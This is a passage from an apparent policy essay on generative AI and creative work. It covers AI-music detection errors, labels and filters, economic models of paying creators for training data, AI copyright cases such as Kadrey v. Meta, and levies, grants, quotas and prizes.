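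### When detectors are wrong

Deezer's detector looks for faint traces that each music generator leaves in the sound. Deezer, which sells the detector, says it misses about two in every 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human-made ones. Deezer receives up to 90,000 tracks a day that aren't AI-generated, so that rate could mean up to nine wrongly flagged tracks a day, or about 3,300 a year. If the real rate were 1%, there could be up to 900 a day.

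Deezer applies its label to whole albums to reduce mistakes. Whether this helps depends on how many flagged tracks trigger the label. If one were enough, an album of ten human-made tracks would have up to ten times a single track's risk of being mislabeled. If most tracks had to be flagged, the risk would be much smaller, though an unusual instrument or vocal effect could still cause the same mistake on every track.

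The harm from mistaking a musician's work for AI depends on the penalty. A wrong label may put off some listeners, but a musician whom Deezer stops recommending loses one of the main ways for strangers to find her. She would lose her royalties on TIDAL, which doesn't pay for fully AI-generated tracks, and she could lose her whole shop under Bandcamp's ban. An established band can point to years of concerts as proof, but a beginner who records alone may have only project files and early drafts, so she needs a person at the platform who is willing to look at them.

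According to iMusician's *YouTube to automatically label AI videos*, YouTube creators who think an AI label is wrong can change it themselves, unless they used YouTube's own AI tools or the file carries C2PA metadata (a standard record of a file's origin) showing that it is entirely AI-generated. This protects honest creators from wrong labels, but it also lets dishonest ones remove correct labels.

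### Whether audiences use the information

Even a correct label may have little effect, because people who rate a work lower for being AI-made may still pay as much for it. A label may even attract some listeners, since 61% of streaming users in the 2026 Ipsos survey said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity.

Incomplete labelling can also give false reassurance. Suppose 400 of 1,000 new tracks are AI-generated and a service labels 300 of them. Of the 700 unlabelled tracks, 100 are then AI-generated, but listeners may assume that all 700 are human-made.

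Deezer's filter will matter more for listeners' freedom of choice than for musicians' income. If AI tracks get 0.3% of genuine streams, and the 41% of users who want a filter all turned on one that blocked all AI music, that share would fall to about 0.18%. The real drop would be smaller, because people who want the filter probably play less AI music than others do. Filters would matter much more if AI music became popular.

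### The case against exclusion

People who make music with AI can object that exclusion punishes them for their tools. Someone who can't sing or afford a studio may spend weeks on the lyrics and choose among hundreds of AI-generated versions, but Deezer treats the result the same as a track made in ten seconds. Attitudes also vary between countries, so a single worldwide rule imposes the preferences of some audiences on others. In the Ipsos survey, 61% of Brazilians called AI a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35% across all eight countries.

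Listeners who like AI music have a simpler complaint, which is that a blanket ban on recommending it mostly affects them. A recommender could keep AI songs away from people who skip them and still offer them to people who play them to the end. The new filter lets users remove AI tracks but not ask for more of them. Spotify's exception for people who follow AI Personas is fairer to these listeners, although they first have to find such an artist on their own.

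The best reply is that each recommendation also affects other musicians, because AI tracks take up trial views that human beginners need and, under pro-rata payment, draw money from every other artist. But limiting the number of trials per uploader would address much of the problem without the need to detect AI music. It would stop a company from taking thousands of trials, while a person who released one carefully made AI song would get the same chance as a guitarist. The service would need to check uploaders' identities, since a company could otherwise open thousands of accounts.

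Exclusion also gives platforms more power over culture. A company that can hide 42 million tracks because of how people made them could hide other music for worse reasons, and musicians would struggle to prove it. Some platforms also have a stake in these decisions. Deezer earns money from detection, while YouTube offers its own video generators and decides which AI-generated videos need a label. Outside auditors could check a random sample of excluded works and publish the error rates, including those for beginners and for music from countries that supplied little of the detector's training data.

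## Paying creators and changing copyright

Governments and courts could make AI companies pay the people whose work they train on, or let creators refuse. Many creators want both. The UK government's consultation on copyright and AI drew about 10,000 responses through its website, and Woodbridge and O'Hare report in *Dream Machine* (2026) that 88% of these respondents wanted companies to license works in every case. Only 3% backed the government's plan, which would have let companies use any work whose owner hadn't opted out. People with strong views are the most likely to answer a consultation, so the public may be less united.

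Paying creators would raise their income. It would protect their influence over culture only if people still saw their work, or if creators could refuse to take part and their refusal made a difference.

### When payment costs creators their customers

Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, modelled a platform, such as a stock photo site, that sells works by two creators alongside works by its own AI, which it trains on theirs. Customers' tastes lie along a line, with the weaker creator at one end and the stronger at the other. Each customer compares three values and picks the highest, or buys nothing if all three are negative:

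weaker creator's work = her quality − price − customer's distance from her

stronger creator's work = her quality − price − customer's distance from her

AI-generated work = AI quality − AI price − prompting effort

Distance measures how badly a work fits the customer's taste. An AI-generated work always fits, because customers prompt for exactly what they want. In the main version of the model, prompting takes no effort if the AI has trained on both creators' work. If it has trained on only one creator's work, the effort grows with the customer's distance from that creator. If a creator leaves, the platform loses her training data, so it wants to keep both creators.

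The platform sets one price for the two creators' works and another for the AI's, and gives each creator a fixed share of her own sales. Luo and colleagues compare two rules. Under the first, creators aren't paid for training data and must let the AI train on their work to sell there. Under the second, they can opt out, and those who allow training split a share of the AI's revenue equally.

The table applies their formulas to the values in their illustrations, scaled to 1,000 customers. The creators' works have qualities worth $4 and $7, and creators get 30% of revenue.

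| | Before AI | AI without payment | AI with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of human works | $2.75 | $3.51 | $6.25 |
| Price of AI works | – | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Weaker creator's customers | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger creator's customers | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI's customers | – | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income | $103 | $52 | $763 |
| Stronger creator's income | $351 | $367 | $904 |
| Customers' surplus | $981 | $621 | $28 |
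| Platform's profit | $1,059 | $4,289 | $3,889 |

Staying on the site costs the weaker creator $52. Without payment for training data, she will leave unless her sales bring in that much, so the platform keeps the price of human works low enough that 49 people still buy hers. With payment, she earns $763 from the AI's sales even if nobody buys her work. The platform then has no reason to protect her sales, so it raises the price of human works, and most customers switch to the AI, although the AI is no better or cheaper than before.

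The two creators gain, but customers lose almost all their surplus. Total surplus, which is everyone's gains minus the creators' costs, still rises by about 5% because more customers get works that fit their tastes exactly. The platform earns less, so at these values it would pay only if the law required it.

Better AI widens the gap between outcomes under the two rules. Without payment, the platform charges more for AI works, but the creators' prices and sales don't change. With payment, if the AI's quality before training on the creators' work rose by $1.50, the AI would take every customer and each creator would earn $1,050. Creators would then have a financial interest in the AI that replaced them. The weaker creator would earn seven times as much as she did before AI, but nobody would see a picture she made. The AI's pictures might keep some of her style, but what they showed would depend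 on the customers and the model.

The model isn't based on sales data, and its result depends heavily on having only two creators. On a site with hundreds of thousands of contributors, losing one of them would hardly affect the AI, so the platform would have little reason to protect that person's sales even without payment. Payment would then do less extra harm to sales than the model suggests, but each contributor's share would also be tiny. Luo and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness: a platform with permanent rights to old works wouldn't need to keep their creators happy.

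Other assumptions matter less. If the platform shared the AI's revenue according to quality instead of equally, about $208 would move from the weaker creator to the stronger, but the weaker one would still sell nothing. Harder prompting would win back customers for her, but in this example only if the effort were worth more than $3.62 per work. The model also holds the quality of the creators' work fixed, so it can't show whether someone with no customers would keep making anything new.

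### Paying for scarcity or originality

A platform could instead pay for works that succeed with audiences. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) proposes a fixed bonus for every work whose revenue passes a threshold, however its creator made it, so the platform wouldn't need an AI detector.

The bonus favours human work only indirectly. In the model, a person can make a work in her own style at some cost, or have AI make one for nothing in a style she can't control. AI makes too many works in some styles and too few in others. A work's revenue depends on how crowded its style is:

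revenue = creators' share × (demand for the style / supply of works in that style)ᵃ

With a = 0.5, a work in a style with four times as much demand as supply earns twice as much as one in a style where demand equals supply. Works in undersupplied styles are therefore the most likely to reach the threshold, and people are better than AI at making them.

Chaimanowong simulated ten generations of an AI system that retrained on the works on a platform, where the audience's tastes formed two clusters. Without a bonus, by the tenth generation most works fell between the clusters, where few people wanted them. The best of the three bonuses tested kept works much closer to what the audience wanted and raised the platform's total profit by about 8%.

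But the platform has an incentive to pay only while its AI serves some of the audience poorly. In a simpler example, half the audience wants styles that AI neglects. If 15% of AI works are in those styles, the platform makes the most profit by paying a bonus. If 20% are, it makes the most by paying nothing and letting everyone use AI. The assumption that people can't steer AI for free is also doubtful. A company that learned to prompt for neglected styles could collect the bonuses. Fake listeners could also push a work past the threshold.

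*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI company that buys new work from creators to train on. If the company is the only large buyer, it can hold prices down, so creators put in less effort than would be best for society. To get more effort from a creator, the company must raise the price it pays for all her effort, so each extra hour costs the company twice the least she would accept for that hour alone.

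Creators whose work resembles nobody else's suffer most. An extra hour of their effort is always worth the same to the company, so the company buys only half as much effort as would be best. Creators who follow the same trends duplicate one another, so their extra effort becomes much more valuable if they cut back. In a large market of such creators, the company buys about 79% of the best amount. Dai and colleagues call this gap the originality penalty. It means that original creators fall further short of what would be best, not that they earn less than imitators.

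The gap may grow over time. As AI improves, imitators rely on it more, so their work becomes more alike and less useful for training. If the company pays everyone the same price, that price falls and original creators may leave. The AI then reaches a limit that no amount of imitative work can raise. Dai and colleagues admit that original creators wouldn't leave if the company could recognise their work and pay more for it.

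Dai and colleagues' remedy is an intermediary that would bargain for all creators at once, much like the societies that collect royalties for songwriters. It would pay each creator for effort, plus a fixed sum based on what their work contributed. In the model, this restores the best level of effort, but the intermediary has to know how original each creator is. They treat the scheme as a benchmark rather than a finished policy.

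The model fits reference works better than fiction because it defines originality as not sharing other creators' errors about a single best answer, and a novel has no such answer. In the model, creators also have no customers besides AI companies, so nobody makes anything if those companies can train for free. But most unpaid illustrators on Pixiv kept posting.

| Proposal | What creators are paid for | Effect on human work | Effect on variety |
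|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI revenue (Luo and colleagues) | Letting the AI train on their work | The weaker creator stays but sells nothing | Not modelled beyond matching customers' tastes |
| Bonus for revenue (Chaimanowong) | Works that earn more than a threshold | More of it, if AI neglects some styles | Closer to the range the audience wants |
| Intermediary (Dai and colleagues) | Effort and contribution to training | As much effort as is best for society | Original creators no longer fall furthest short |

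Of the three, only Chaimanowong's bonus depends on people choosing a creator's work, so it is the most likely to protect the creator's audience as well as their income.

### What licences pay for

Actual deals look more like the first proposal than the other two. In late 2025, Universal Music settled its lawsuit against Udio and agreed to license recordings to it. Warner Music also made deals then with the music generators Udio and Suno. In 2024, the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 per book for a three-year licence to train AI on it. Chaimanowong describes a fund at the image site Shutterstock that shares licensing money among contributors according to how many works they supplied. Paying by volume could reward people for submitting AI-generated images that the site fails to detect.

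*What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies usually license music for a flat fee per catalogue or genre, so creators' pay doesn't rise with the AI's revenue. Paying royalties would require estimating how much each catalogue contributed to the AI's output. The researchers trained an audio model on 22 catalogues and compared such estimates with the effect of leaving each catalogue out. One method's scores moved in the wrong direction for six of the 22 creators, and another's for three. Fixed fees were the better choice for nearly all the creators because royalties would have been too unpredictable.

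The largest known payment came from a lawsuit over pirated books. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that a $1.5 billion settlement between authors and Anthropic won approval in July 2026. It pays roughly $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books, often split with a publisher. The judge in the case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, had ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, so the settlement pays authors for past copying without giving them any say over future models.

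An author who turns down $2,500 for the use of her book in training gives up the money but has almost no effect on a model trained on millions of books. Her refusal matters more if a company wants to copy her voice by training a model on her complete works. A rule requiring consent for such training could protect a distinctive writer better than a small fee.

### Market dilution in court

US law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". One of the four factors judges weigh is the effect on the market for the original. Courts have usually looked for copies that replace the original. Under a broader theory, market dilution, a company harms authors if it trains a model on their books and that model floods the market with competing books, even if none of the new books copies any particular one.

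Judge Vince Chhabria set out the dilution theory in *Kadrey v. Meta* in June 2025. Thirteen authors, most of them famous novelists, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Legal Newsline reports that he rejected their two main claims of harm. Llama could reproduce only short snippets of the books, and he held that the authors had no right to the market for licensing books as training data. He called dilution the "potentially winning argument".

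He reasoned that a model can produce endless books with a tiny fraction of the usual time and effort. Such books might not hurt well-known authors, he wrote, but could "prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed", as quoted in Publishers Weekly. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, he also rejected Meta's suggestion that making companies pay for books would harm the public.

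Meta won anyway. Chhabria found its use of the books "highly transformative", meaning it served a very different purpose from the originals. Chauvet and Lam (2025) explain in *Second District Court Finds Fair Use in Evaluating Use of Copyrighted Works* that the authors therefore had to win decisively on market harm. They hadn't mentioned dilution in their complaint, and Chhabria found, in a passage quoted by Barry Sookman (2025), that they "presented no meaningful evidence on market dilution at all". He expected authors to win often in future cases if they brought better evidence.

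Two days earlier, in the Anthropic case, Judge William Alsup had rejected the same theory. Mass Law Blog reports that he compared training a model to teaching "schoolchildren to write well", which copyright law doesn't forbid. Chhabria called the comparison "inapt" because a model lets one person mass-produce books. Chhabria has the better argument about scale, but Alsup's view is closer to how copyright has traditionally treated competition.

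Authors would have a better case now than in 2025 because sales data on self-published novels have since appeared, though the data don't establish that AI caused the fall in revenue. They would still face two other problems. A model trained without their particular books would probably still flood the market, so they would struggle to blame the flood on the copying of those books. And the authors best able to sue are famous ones, who have the least to fear from dilution. The next Agatha Christie may not have published anything yet, in which case she would have no copyright to sue over.

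Other courts have focused on licensing. On September 29, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled for Thomson Reuters, which had sued the start-up Ross Intelligence for using its legal summaries to train a rival search tool. Mills reports that the court rejected fair use where a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging, which conflicts with Chhabria's view of licensing. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026), who writes for a group that represents copyright owners, expects the court's reasoning to extend to generative AI. But Ross's tool searched for legal material rather than writing it, so the case has little bearing on dilution.

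The next major test is a group of lawsuits against OpenAI in New York. In October, the Copyright Alliance (2026) urged the court to count harm to licensing markets. The Authors Alliance, a group of authors who favour broad access to knowledge, opposes the dilution theory and warns that a rule made for AI would later apply to other technologies. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) reports that 55 other groups and individuals have also submitted their views to the court. The main objection to the dilution theory is that "Competition Is Not Infringement", as the subtitle of the R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) puts it.

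A complete victory in court would give authors income and bargaining power, but it might not reduce the number of AI books. If courts based their decision on licensing, companies could buy licences and carry on. If courts accepted the dilution argument, companies would have to pay damages or settle, but those with enough money could still license books or train on ones whose copyright has expired.

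### Works without a human author

Copyright also affects what companies can do with AI-generated works. In March 2025, a US appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to get copyright. The US Copyright Office had already advised that writing a prompt isn't enough, though people can own the parts they write, edit or arrange themselves. In 2023, it recognized copyright in the text and layout of the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not in the individual pictures, which came from Midjourney. Some courts elsewhere are more generous to people who prompt. In 2023, a Beijing court gave a man copyright in a picture he had generated with AI.

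Under the American rule, anyone can copy a wholly AI-generated novel and sell it for less. A company with 100,000 titles that each sell a few copies has little to fear, since nobody would bother to copy them. But if a film studio has no copyright in its hit film, it may be unable to stop other companies from selling it. Studios and publishers that hope for hits therefore have a reason to leave at least some creative decisions to people.

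The rule is therefore more directly connected to human influence than payment for training data is. But the protection is weak, because a publisher could have someone rewrite a few chapters and own those, or hide its use of AI and hope nobody checks. The rule also doesn't stop sales or streaming royalties, because shops and music services can pay for works nobody owns.

### Levies and grants

A levy would take a share of AI companies' revenue without anyone having to prove which works a model used. Many European countries already collect a similar levy on devices that can store copied music and films. France requires that a quarter of this money go to supporting new work, live performance and training for artists.

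Suno has reported annual revenue of $300 million, according to Zhang and colleagues. A 10% levy would raise $30 million, about as much as human musicians on a service the size of Spotify might lose to AI tracks each year at today's listening rates. But the levy would hardly reduce the number of AI tracks, since tracks that nobody plays earn no revenue that could be taxed.

A fee per upload, like a cap on uploads, wouldn't depend on detecting AI. At $1 a track, a band would pay $12 to upload a 12-track album, while the people who upload nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day to Deezer would together pay about $33 million a year. Many of them would presumably stop.

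Governments could spend the money from a levy on grants to artists. Ireland began an unusually good test of such grants in 2022, when it chose 2,000 artists at random from eligible applicants and paid them €325 a week. The government's evaluation found that recipients spent several more hours a week on their art and produced more work than applicants who had missed out, and the government decided to make the scheme permanent. The scheme cost about €34 million a year, so a 10% levy on Suno alone could cover most of a similar one.

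Choosing recipients at random also reduces the danger that officials will reward artists who flatter them, though a government could still threaten to end the scheme. Grants keep people making art, which payment for training data may not do, but grants don't bring those people an audience.

### Quotas and prizes

Quotas do act on audiences, by reserving space for certain works. South Korea requires cinemas to show domestic films on a minimum number of days each year, and in 2006 it halved that number to 73. Korean films' share of the market fell from over 60% that year to about 42% in 2008, but was close to 60% again by 2013. Too many other things changed to isolate the quota's effect, but Korean films evidently didn't need the larger quota to recover.

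France has required radio stations to play a minimum share of French-language songs since 1996. Some stations met the quota by repeating the same few hits, so in 2016 parliament limited how much a station's ten most-played French songs could count toward it. A quota for human-made music could fail in the same way, giving established stars more airtime and beginners none.

It is also hard to define which songs should count toward a quota. Canada's radio quota uses a points system, and in 1991 songs by Bryan Adams, one of the country's biggest stars, didn't qualify as Canadian because he had recorded them abroad and written them with a foreign producer. Regulators would face many more such cases with songs that people and AI made together, and they couldn't decide them by checking a birthplace or passport.

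A quota for human-made works would have more effect if it covered recommendations rather than catalogues. The European Union requires video services to fill at least 30% of their catalogues with European works, but a film can sit in a catalogue without anyone watching it. Music services could easily meet a quota on recommendations today, since AI tracks account for so little listening. It would still be useful as insurance, because it would be much harder to introduce once companies and listeners depended on AI music.

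Human-only prizes are cheaper and require less legislation. The Grammy Awards have accepted only human creators since 2023, although the creators' recordings may contain AI-generated material if the human contribution is meaningful. Prizes can draw attention to winners for years, as the Queen Elizabeth piano competition did for its most successful contestants. They could therefore help a few unknown people build an audience, which a licence fee does not do.

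Organisers can't enforce such rules with a detector alone, as the Caine Prize's dispute over its winning story shows. But a prize has only a handful of finalists, so judges could ask each one for early drafts and discuss how they made the work. A streaming service can't do this for the tens of thousands of tracks it receives each day.
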